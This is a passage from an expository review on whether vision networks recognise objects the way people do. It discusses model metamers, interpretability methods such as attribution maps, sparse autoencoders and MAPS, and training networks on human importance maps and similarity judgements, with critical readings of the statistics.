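Here ‖*A*‖ is the length of the arrow whose coordinates are the activations in *A*, so the mismatch is 0 when the two lists of activations are identical. Software repeatedly adjusted the pixels to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's weights. Later stages receive only what the chosen stage passes on, so they match too, and the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. Earlier stages may still respond differently to the two images, as *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* explains for human vision.

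People then saw the metamers and chose one of 16 categories for each. They could generally recognise those from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. But recognition declined for later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still recognised these images as well as they recognised photographs. This happened with all ten standard networks tested, including a vision transformer and two versions of CLIP. The same thing happened with sounds in two networks trained to recognise spoken words.

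If a person can see that one image is a horse and the other is noise, the processing behind their answer must preserve the difference between the two. The network's stage represents both the same way, so the network has discarded information that people use, and its steps up to that stage can't be the same as theirs.

Training networks to rely less on texture made their metamers no easier to recognise, so texture is not the explanation. Training without labels didn't solve the problem either. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes that software has chosen to make the network give the wrong label, helped more. It made the metamers easier for people to recognise, although those from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs.

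The results also show that a brain-prediction score is weak evidence about the steps of computation. Among 26 networks, how well a network predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex had a correlation of 0.45 with how well people recognised its metamers, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

One objection is that nobody meets such images outside a laboratory. Feather and colleagues point out that many different functions fit the same training data, so it is unsurprising that systems which agree on natural images diverge on others. The failure may not matter to someone who only needs the right label on ordinary photographs, but it matters for the third degree, because a claim about steps covers what a system would do with any input.

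A deeper objection is that every recognition system might have its own oddities, people included. If we could read your brain's activity precisely enough to make metamers for you, perhaps your neighbour would see only noise. Nobody can do this yet, but researchers can show one network's metamers to other networks. The other networks usually failed to recognise them, and the ones they did recognise were largely those that people recognised, with a correlation of at least 0.86. Much of what separates a network from people therefore also separates it from other networks. In response to the objection, the researchers argue that some changes to training and design greatly reduced these oddities, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree.

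Later work supports this account. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that people can't recognise late-stage metamers made from a single network. Metamers made to match several networks at once were easier to recognise, presumably because the networks don't share the same oddities. *MAME* introduces a method that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, which may eventually help answer the question about your neighbour.

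Passing the metamer test would prove little by itself. A network that only copied its input from stage to stage would pass, because no other image would produce the same activations as the original photograph, but it would recognise nothing. Failure is more informative, because it rules out the tested stage as a full account of how people recognise things and shows roughly where the network goes wrong.

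### How close must the match be?

Many algorithms can compute the same function, and each can run on different kinds of hardware. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Anyone who claims that two systems share an algorithm must therefore specify which differences between them count as hardware differences and which as differences in the steps.

A network that passes its activations through one layer three times gives exactly the same result as a network with three identical layers in a row. The first has a feedback loop, as the brain does, and the second doesn't, but both perform the same three operations in the same order. It seems best to treat the loop as a difference in hardware. If so, a standard CNN's lack of loops would not by itself prove that its steps differ from the brain's.

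The evidence on feedback is also complicated. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested people and a wide range of networks on objects that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled, conditions in which researchers think feedback helps the brain. They describe a "nuanced relationship" between feedback, network size and performance.

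A description such as "it starts with edges and ends with whole objects" is too coarse to be useful, because it fits the brain and nearly every trained network. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks of different designs and found that all of them predicted human brain activity well after training and fitting. The nine may share an algorithm in some broad sense, or the comparison may have been too coarse to detect their differences. The experiments with confounded pictures make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

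A description can also be too detailed. If every neuron has to match, no machine will qualify, and neither will another person. A sensible limit is to require a machine to match a person no more closely than people match one another. This is the principle behind the NeuroAI Turing Test, which Höfling and colleagues adopt. The Glasgow street scenes illustrate this limit. People used different parts of the vehicle, but nearly all went through the same three stages. A network that used the wheel and dropped the pedestrian halfway would match a person who used the windscreen as closely as a person who used the badge does.

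Within that limit, the right level of detail depends on the purpose. Someone worried about reliability needs to distinguish the adding system from the both-parts system, because only the adding system will call a picture with no mouth a face. Checking the eyes first always gives the same answer as checking both parts together, so that difference matters mainly to a scientist who wants to explain reaction times or an engineer who wants to save computing power.

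### No study has yet met the third degree

No published study appears to show a person and a network processing the same features through the same steps to reach the same answer. Studies of people and studies of machines have used different pictures and tasks. Duan and colleagues did not test a network, and the anagram researchers did not record brain activity.

Accounts of how networks recognise things are becoming very detailed. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how CLIP recognises a mobile phone. Early layers respond to its uniform blue colour, middle layers to the keypad, and later layers to a device with buttons and then to a device for communication. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies parts of one transformer, BEiT, that determine how it separates an object from its background when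 the cues conflict. But we have no equally detailed account of how a person recognises a phone to compare with the first finding, and the second still needs testing in other networks.

Brain recordings of animals allow a closer comparison. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that good predictions of brain activity may not indicate "algorithmic or mechanistic alignment". In related work, Prince (2025) fitted two versions of ResNet-50, a standard one and one made robust to adversarial changes, to recordings from face-selective areas in two macaques. The method then alters pictures in small increments that the fitted model predicts will steadily change a site's response, and checks whether the real response changes as predicted. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more photographs,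 but like the earlier experiments that used networks to drive neurons, it can't show that the steps of computation are the same.

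## How does this agenda relate to the interpretability of vision models?

The detailed account of how CLIP recognises a mobile phone comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks and how to explain it to people. Interpretability and the Glasgow agenda are easy to confuse, because both promise to open a "black box". Between them they raise three separate questions:

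- What does the network compute?
- Can people understand it?
- Do people compute it too?

A program that answers "horse" whenever it finds a certain watermark is easy to understand, but no person recognises horses that way. An exact electronic copy of your visual system, neuron by neuron, would recognise horses just as you do, but nobody could explain how, because nobody can yet explain how you do it.

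Real networks fall between these extremes. The view-invariant autoencoder came closest to people in the Glasgow face experiment, but it describes a face with 512 numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. Daube and colleagues used a face generator partly because it let them relate the network's predictions to face shape without interpreting its internal transformations.

Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, distinguish two meanings of "interpretable". AI researchers try to understand how the parts of a model contribute to its output, while neuroscientists need an explicit match between those parts and something they study, such as a brain area or feedback between areas. An engineer might know exactly how a unit affects the answer "horse", but a neuroscientist would still call the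 unit uninterpretable if it corresponds to nothing known in the brain.

Kar and colleagues argue that the two fields can pursue their aims independently and in parallel. That seems right, but interpretability in the neuroscientific sense still requires less than algorithmic equivalence. A researcher could assign a layer to area V4 because it predicts V4's activity well. But the texture system perfectly predicted the size system, so such a match may be weak evidence that the layer and V4 work the same way.

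### Maps of important pixels

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, according to the method used. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Occlusion methods cover one patch at a time and record how far the output falls.

Gradient and occlusion methods can disagree even when both work correctly. The both-parts system from the face example might use the smaller of its scores for eyes and mouth as its confidence in "face". If a picture scores 2 for eyes and 1 for mouth, the confidence is 1. Making the mouth slightly clearer raises the confidence, but making the eyes clearer doesn't, so a gradient method gives all the importance to the mouth. Covering either part lowers the confidence to 0, so occlusion gives them equal importance.

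To compare such a map with people, researchers need a human map, which they have to get from behaviour, for example with Bubbles or reverse correlation, because they can't calculate gradients for a brain. Even if the two maps were identical, they would only show that the person and the network rely on the same parts of the image. Both might rely on a horse's head, for example, but the person might use its outline while the network uses the texture of the coat.

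### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation gives a better idea of *what* a unit responds to. Software repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise the activation of one unit or a combination of units. The resulting picture activates the unit strongly, but other things may activate it too, and a comparison with people would have to include them.

Before comparing VGG-16's dimensions with people's, Mahner and colleagues examined the network's dimensions with three standard interpretability techniques. They made attribution maps for the dimensions, generated pictures that scored highly on them, and changed the colour, shape or background of photographs. The results largely agreed with the labels people had given the dimensions, so the network seemed to represent properties like "round" and "food-related" much as people do.

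The direct comparison showed less similarity between the network and people. The best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80, but the match declined steadily for the others. The network's animal dimension included cages and mesh, and its "string" dimension included objects without string, possibly because they were thin and curvy. The three techniques had mostly confirmed what the researchers expected. The differences appeared when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse.

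### Splitting activations into separate features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units, and a mane produces the activations (1, 0), a wheel produces (0, 1) and a beak produces (0.7, 0.7). Each unit responds to two of the three things, so neither has a simple meaning.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three features. It is a small extra network that turns a layer's activations, *a*, into a longer list of numbers, *z*, and then uses *z* to rebuild the activations as *â*. In the usual form, training minimises

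‖*â* − *a*‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in *z*)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second favours explaining each picture with few features. For instance, mixing 0.7 of "mane" with 0.7 of "wheel" would reconstruct the beak's activations with a total of 1.4. A separate "beak" feature would do it with a total of 1, so the second term favours the separate feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people have anything similar to these new model features. The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of six networks and compared the features with fMRI recordings from eight people looking at photographs. For each voxel, they searched for the feature whose activation most closely tracked the voxel's activity, scoring the match on a scale where 1 is perfect.

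The best match for any voxel was 0.76, but the average voxel's best match was only about 0.24, even with every layer of all six networks to choose from. Noise in the recordings would lower any score. Features that matched brain areas selective for faces or words also responded to faces or words. This method is stricter than linear predictivity because it matches one feature to one voxel instead of combining thousands of features. But everyone saw ordinary photographs, so the problem of confounded properties remains.

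### Tracing circuits

Other researchers trace circuits, groups of connected units that do a particular job. The Transmitter's *Trading places* contrasts this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, with earlier work on how inputs relate to outputs, such as why a system refused a loan to one person but not another. It compares mechanistic interpretability to connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons.

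In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the field's explanations to be causal and falsifiable. For example, a researcher who thinks a circuit detects manes can switch it off and check whether the network stops recognising horses by their manes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the fit between an explanation and the model "explanatory faithfulness".

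Circuit tracing comes closest of these tools to what the third degree of equivalence requires, because it follows the steps inside the network. A comparison with people would also require knowing the steps in the brain, but there researchers mostly have to rely on recordings because they can't switch off a chosen group of neurons in a volunteer.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

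An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

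Morcos and Leavitt had already warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that relying on intuition and individual examples risks "illusory progress". A sensible precaution is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. If its features look just as meaningful, the results probably reflect the method or the pictures more than what the trained network learned.

### Showing people only what the map marks

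Attribution maps need a test that doesn't depend on whether they look right. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) proposed one based on behaviour. They adapted 11 networks to recognise ten kinds of object and applied 12 attribution methods. Switching methods changed a map far more than retraining the network from a different random start did, so anyone who uses a single method may be learning mostly about that method.

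To test a map, the researchers keep only the pixels it ranks highest, such as the top 5%, and turn the rest grey. They then measure whether an observer still recognises the objects, and whether the photographs that are easy or hard to recognise are the same ones as when the whole picture is visible. They call the second measure consistency. It is a correlation across photographs, so it differs from the error consistency used in studies of mistakes.

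The researchers first tried the procedure on pairs of networks, because they could check the answer by comparing the maps directly. With ResNet-50 as the target, the methods that gave the two networks more similar maps also tended to produce more similar behaviour on the masked pictures. The correlation was 0.70, which is somewhat generous because the researchers took the highest value across mask sizes.

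Noise Tunnel Saliency, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture, was the best method on average across all the pairs, with a behavioural correlation of 0.73. The worst, Deconvolution, scored 0.66. But agreement between networks doesn't prove that a map is faithful to either of them. A method that traced the outline of the object would give every network a similar map, whatever features each one used.

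The researchers then showed 56 people masked versions of 40 held-back photographs. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and people then chose which of two objects it had shown. The masks came from ConvNeXt, the CNN whose pattern of successes on whole photographs was most like people's. With the best method's masks, people were right 84% of the time when they could see only 5% of the pixels, compared with 50% for guessing.

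Muzellec and colleagues compared these masks with masks made by Bubbles. The Bubbles masks took about 36,000 human trials to make. The network produced its masks without any, although choosing the network required people's answers to whole photographs. People were significantly more accurate with the network's masks (p = 0.016), but the masks' advantage in consistency did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

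High accuracy alone doesn't show that a mask preserves the way people recognise a photograph. When the researchers showed the whole object without its background, accuracy was 93% but consistency was only 0.38. The lowest consistency for the network's masks was slightly higher, at 0.40.

The evidence that the choice of attribution method affects the match with people also has a problem. The paper reports that ConvNeXt's performance matched people's pattern significantly better on the best method's masks than on the worst's (p = 0.009). But the test statistic printed beside that figure, 1.888 with five degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p of about 0.06 even in a one-sided test. Similar comparisons with two monkeys, and with recordings from their inferotemporal cortex, did favour the better method (p = 0.019 and 0.017).

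MAPS is an advance on judging maps by eye because a bad map can fail the test. It shows that the marked pixels are *sufficient* for people to recognise many objects, but not that people need them, since nobody saw the images with only the marked pixels removed. Like the maps, the masks identify places in an image without identifying which properties matter there.

### Can people understand the features of current networks?

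MAPS concerns whether people use what a network uses. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can understand a network's features at all. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of images to serve many purposes.

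An older test of interpretability shows people some pictures that strongly activate a unit and some that hardly activate it. People then choose which of two new pictures also activates the unit strongly. But they can choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit detects. If the weak examples all show corn and so does one of the new pictures, the other is the better guess.

To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).

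An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 above the transformer, at 83% to 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26 above its own. But the two are practically tied if we divide each gain by the largest gain possible, since (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) is 0.58 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) is 0.57. The control shows that we can't rank these networks by their old scores, but it doesn't show which network is easier to understand.

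For the replacement test, which has no wrong option to eliminate, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network. They took 559 photographs from a wide range of categories and, for each one, selected the three features that contributed most to the network's label. For each feature, people saw a generated picture that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and maps of where it was active in those photographs.

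In one task, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Their score, called localisability, depends on how the activation at that place ranks among all the pixels. It is adjusted so that a click on average activation scores 50. If the average activation ranks above 60% of the pixels and a person clicks on a spot that ranks above 80%, the click scores 75, because its rank is halfway between the average's rank and the top.

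In the other task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Software measured how well each description fitted the pictures (plausibility) and how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks.

| Network | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
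|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood ViT-B better than any of the four foundation models, which are about the same size, on all three measures. They were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features least accurately and agreed least about what those features were. People's confidence that they understand a network is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

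The size of ViT-B's lead is less certain, because an attribution method determined the "right" place to click. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

The choice of pictures may also have helped the two older networks. The researchers trained the autoencoders and selected the features using ImageNet photographs and categories, which suits networks trained to name those categories. A foundation model's clearest features might concern things outside ImageNet's categories. The researchers also tested only one network of ViT-B's size trained on labels, so it's hard to say whether foundation-style training in general causes the difference.

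The features also depend partly on chance. When the researchers retrained the autoencoders from a different random start, between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the original features had a reasonably close counterpart in the new set. Leaving out the unstable features changed no network's localisability by more than 3.3 points, so the scores seem more stable than the individual features. Researchers should check that a particular feature reappears after retraining before claiming that people share it.

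### Does being like people make a network easier to understand?

Colin and colleagues also found that a high score was most strongly associated with how concentrated a feature's activation was, and concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability. If a feature is active across half the picture instead of one small part, people have nothing definite to point at and must guess what the active areas have in common.

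They then compared three kinds of human alignment:

| What the network shared with people | Correlation with localisability | p |
|---|---|---|
| Broad similarity judgements, from the odd-one-out task with everyday objects | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Fine similarity judgements, on two sets of pictures | −0.41 and 0.20 | 0.42 and 0.71 |
| The regions of a picture that people attend to | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The paper concludes that people understand a network better when it groups things into the same broad categories as they do, and that relying on the same regions of an image is not enough. This makes sense, because people can name a feature that is active for all vehicles, but not one that is active for part of a bus, a shadow and a fish, even if it is active exactly where they would look.

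Six networks are too few to establish this, however. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.84 among six items runs from about 0.09 to 0.98, and around 0.14 it runs from about −0.76 to 0.85. The true correlations could therefore be equal or in the opposite order. The researchers also calculated at least 27 such correlations, and a p-value of 0.036 would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. On a second set of broad similarity judgements, the correlation was 0.71, which was not significant.

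The same caution applies to the claim in the paper's title. Localisability had a correlation of −0.48 with accuracy on ImageNet, which is not significant. But six networks are too few to rule out a substantial trade-off between capability and interpretability, so "uncorrelated" is too strong. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical power is limited and that concentrated activation and broad similarity to people may go together, which would make it hard to tell which one matters.

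Even a firm link between people understanding a network and the network resembling them wouldn't show that either quality makes it dependable. The paper warns that a network with more interpretable features may still fail under distribution shift. The watermark program would do very well on the clicking task, because anyone could find the watermark.

### Human comparison as a check and as a risk

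One view is that people provide the outside standard that interpretability lacks. Nobody has a verified account of what a large network computes, and attribution methods contradict one another. Muzellec and colleagues, who include Kar and Kornblith, suggest judging explanations by how well they align with biological data rather than by whether they look right. Mahner and colleagues' results support part of this view, since the comparison with people revealed differences that three interpretability techniques had missed.

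The opposite view is that comparing machines with people encourages researchers to read human concepts into a machine. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models* (2020), a study of networks that process text, points out that people's opinions about which parts of an input matter show whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the network. The paper adds that researchers often want explanations to find a network's faults, which are usually cases where it doesn't behave like a person.

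The horse tag shows that judging explanations by people's responses can give a method a worse score for finding a classifier's fault. Suppose one method correctly marks the tag as the reason for the old classifier's answer, and another wrongly marks the horse. People would say that the horse matters, so the wrong method would agree with them more and get a better score. A behavioural test on people would also favour the wrong method, because people who saw only the tag, with the rest of the picture greyed out, would have to guess what the picture showed.

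The second view is therefore right about explanations of a particular network. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change the picture or the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they cut out the tag and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari. After such a test, a comparison with human data shows whether people depend on the same thing. Before it, human data can help researchers choose which network to study as a model of human vision, as in MAPS, but they can't show that the explanation of that network is true.

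Researchers can use interpretability to find candidate properties to vary with the Glasgow method, such as the blue padding around aeroplanes. An experimenter could then add padding to the stimulus model and measure its effect on people and on the network.

A generative stimulus model could help interpretability in return. If the faces are generated, the experimenter knows every property of every picture and can train a network to depend on one of them, such as jaw width. Researchers could then check whether an attribution map marks the jaw, and whether a sparse autoencoder recovers jaw width as a single feature. This would test both methods against a known answer, at least in simple cases, without assuming that the network sees faces as people do.

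## Does training machines to see more like people make them more reliable?

Researchers can test the agenda's practical promise by making a network more like people and measuring whether it becomes more reliable. They first have to decide which human trait to copy. One group trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important, and another trained them to judge the similarity of objects the way people do.

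### Do accurate networks become more human by themselves?

If recognising things well required doing it the way people do, networks would become more like people as they became more accurate, without special training. Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) tested this with 84 networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*.

Data on which parts of a picture people rely on came from two games. In both, one player looks at a photograph and selects the regions that matter most for recognising the object. These regions appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. In Clicktionary, both players are people. In ClickMe, the second player is a network, VGG-16, so the game could cover 196,499 photographs, compared with 200 in Clicktionary. The importance map for a photograph gives the probability that a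 player selected each pixel. People mostly chose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

The researchers scored each network by correlating its gradient maps with the human maps and dividing the result by 0.66, the correlation between two random halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean the network matched people as well as one half of the players matched the other.

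No network came close. The best, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the score fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, with 85.8% on ImageNet, but its maps scored only 22%. BagNet-33, which uses only small patches, had the same score with an accuracy of 63%. The researchers also used the average of all the human maps, a blob near the centre, as the prediction for every photograph, and only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this average.

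A second experiment tested how people use the important regions. The researchers showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible, and gave them about half a second to say whether each contained an animal. They compared how quickly people and networks became more accurate as more pixels were visible. BagNet-33 was the most human-like of the ordinary networks on this test despite its poor score on the maps, so here too, which network is more human-like depends on the measure.

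*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. On a corrected version of ImageNet, 111 were as accurate as people and another four were more accurate. The match with human importance maps improved with accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then dropped steeply. The networks' predictions of monkey brain activity improved and then worsened in much the same way. Training data and methods helped to explain which of the less accurate networks had more human-like maps, but not which of the most accurate ones did.

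These results show a decline in how closely networks match brain activity and in how much they rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. But Linsley and colleagues also cite evidence that networks' patterns of errors have become more like people's as accuracy has improved.

The decline also doesn't show that the best networks are unreliable. Fel and colleagues offer two explanations: the networks may have found useful information that people overlook, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish between these. Researchers have to change a network to find out whether making it more human-like would make it less accurate, because a correlation across many networks doesn't show this.

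### Training a network on importance maps

Fel and colleagues made this change with a method they call the neural harmonizer. Besides correcting wrong labels, the harmonizer corrects a network for relying on the wrong place, such as the grass around a horse:

1. The network labels a training photograph, and the software calculates the usual classification loss.
2. The software makes the network's gradient map for that photograph.
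3. It shrinks this map and the human importance map into a series of coarser versions. People's clicks are not accurate to the pixel, so a comparison at full resolution alone would be too strict.
4. At each size, it rescales both maps to have the same average and spread, and sets everything below average to zero. Only the most important regions then count.
5. It measures the differences between the two sets of maps, adds them to the loss, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total.

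The full loss is

classification loss + λ₁ × (differences between the maps) + λ₂ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the two penalties. The last term is the usual penalty for large weights. For photographs without a human map, the software leaves out the map penalty.

The researchers trained four networks this way. A vision transformer (ViT) changed the most: its match with human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's maps also became much more human-like, though its accuracy hardly improved. Making a network's maps more human-like therefore doesn't have to reduce its accuracy.

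The rise to 72.6% is unsurprising, because the harmonizer trains a network on the same kind of map that the researchers used to score it. The experiment with partly hidden pictures is better evidence of a real change, because the harmonized networks, especially the ViT, became more like people in it even though nothing in their training required this.

The choice of map still matters. When the researchers traced the ViT's attention instead of its gradients, the correlation with human maps was 0.393 without the harmonizer and 0.38 with it. They suggest that the harmonizer changed how the network uses visual information to reach a decision, not where it directs its attention. That may be right, but someone who measured only attention would have found no improvement.

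### Did harmonizing make the networks more reliable?

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence of reliability, because the ImageNet test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. A network that stopped using a shortcut might do slightly worse on them, as the shape rule did in the invented horse test. Fel and colleagues suggest their method could help correct the biases networks learn from data, but they report no test under distribution shift.

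Linsley and colleagues later reported that harmonized networks predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex better, and that their sensitivity to adversarial changes became more like people's. The second result is more relevant to reliability, although it describes similarity to people, not how often the networks fail. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre also worked on the original harmonizer, so these results are not an independent assessment.

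The cause of the gain in accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers retrained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with the same settings but without the map penalty, and the results matched the published accuracies. The settings alone don't explain the improvement in those two models. They don't report this check for the ViT, so part of its 4% gain could come from the settings.

Even for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the comparison doesn't show that the *human* content of the maps mattered. Any extra penalty can act as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Training with maps from the wrong photographs would test for this. A second control would replace the human maps with plain outlines of the objects. If outlines worked equally well, the benefit would have come from information about where the object was rather than how people see. Fel and colleagues report neither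 control.

### Training a network on human judgements of similarity

The second approach changes which pictures a network treats as alike, but leaves open which parts of a picture it uses. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) noticed that networks are often good at fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, but poor at broad ones. For example, one ViT represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar.

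The researchers started with the odd-one-out choices that Mahner and colleagues also used. These cover too few photographs to retrain a large network, so the researchers built a substitute for the human judges:

1. They fitted a statistical model to the choices, to estimate how likely people are to pick each photograph in a set of three. This preserves information about where people disagree.
2. They took a large SigLIP network as the "teacher" and fitted an adjustment to its activations, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, so that its choices matched these probabilities. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling, which protected the fine distinctions that the network already made.
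3. They used the adjusted teacher to sort ImageNet's training photographs into 500 groups of similar images. They then drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one group and one from another.
4. The teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out in every set.
5. They retrained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Disagreement among people sets the ceiling at about 66.7%.

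The students learn by minimising a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

difference = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for each photograph and *q* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives a teapot, a horse and a donkey probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% of being the odd one out, and the student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. The difference is 0.36, and it would be 0 if the two sets of probabilities were identical. A second penalty helps keep the student's weights close to their original values, to preserve what it learned earlier.

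To test the retrained networks on new judgements, the researchers asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three ImageNet photographs. When all three photographs came from different categories, the original networks agreed with the most common human answer 36% to 57% of the time. The retrained networks agreed with it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than an individual person did (62%). They could predict the majority better than one person with individual quirks because they had learned from many people's choices.

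The students also became more uncertain about the sets that people found hard. For the broad comparisons, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5, from a range of −0.01 to 0.18. This could help people anticipate when a network will be uncertain. But the measure is of uncertainty about similarity, so it doesn't show that the network is less confident when it mislabels something.

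### Learning from one example and coping with change

Unlike the harmonizer study, this one tested reliability under changed conditions. Muttenthaler and colleagues added a simple classifier to each network's activations and compared the results before and after retraining.

One test used ten collections of pictures, including birds, flowers and scenes, and gave the classifier a single labelled photograph of each category. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and collection. One of the largest gains was in DINOv2's accuracy on pets, which rose to 2.7 times its earlier value.

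Another test used BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks in which the training and test pictures show different kinds of the same thing. A classifier might learn "dog" from spaniels and then have to recognise terriers as dogs. All the networks improved on all four benchmarks.

The BREEDS test does measure performance under distribution shift, but the shift is fairly mild, because the pictures come from ImageNet and retraining had exposed every network to ImageNet photographs. ViT-B had also learned ImageNet's labels in its original training. So although the terriers were new to the added classifier, they were not new to the network beneath it. The turned faces in the Glasgow experiment had the same problem.

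BREEDS also tests exactly what the retraining taught. The retraining moves pictures from the same broad category closer together, which helps a classifier trained on spaniels recognise terriers as dogs. This is useful, but a network could learn that horses belong with other animals and still rely on a shortcut, such as recognising them by a source tag.

The third test used ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people handle better. Every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The paper reports a 1.6-fold gain for CapPa, a network that learned by writing captions. If both figures refer to CapPa, its accuracy rose from about 16% to 25%, so it still got about three-quarters of the pictures wrong.

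These gains were comparable to those from the best methods designed to make networks robust. That is impressive for a method with a different purpose, but engineers can also get similar improvements without human similarity judgements.

### How much of the improvement came from people?

A student in this experiment learns from human judgements, but also from SigLIP, a strong network trained on a huge collection of images and text. Copying SigLIP might be enough to improve a weaker network. The study's preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), therefore includes a control in which the researchers retrained the students in the same way, but with a teacher that they had not adjusted to match people.

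| Measure of human alignment | Student | Original | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Copying the adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out choices | ViT-B | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Odd-one-out choices | DINOv2 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| Similarity ratings, broad | ViT-B | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Similarity ratings, within a category | ViT-B | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Similarity ratings, within a category | ViT-S | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

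The ratings rows give correlations with people's ratings of how similar two objects are. On odd-one-out choices, about half of ViT-B's total improvement came from copying SigLIP and the rest came from the human adjustment. All of DINOv2's improvement came from the human adjustment. But for similarity within a category, such as between two animals or two vehicles, copying SigLIP produced nearly all of ViT-B's improvement and all of ViT-S's.

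The control therefore shows that human data made the networks' *broad* categories more human-like. Extra training and an extra penalty can't fully explain the change, because the control networks had both.

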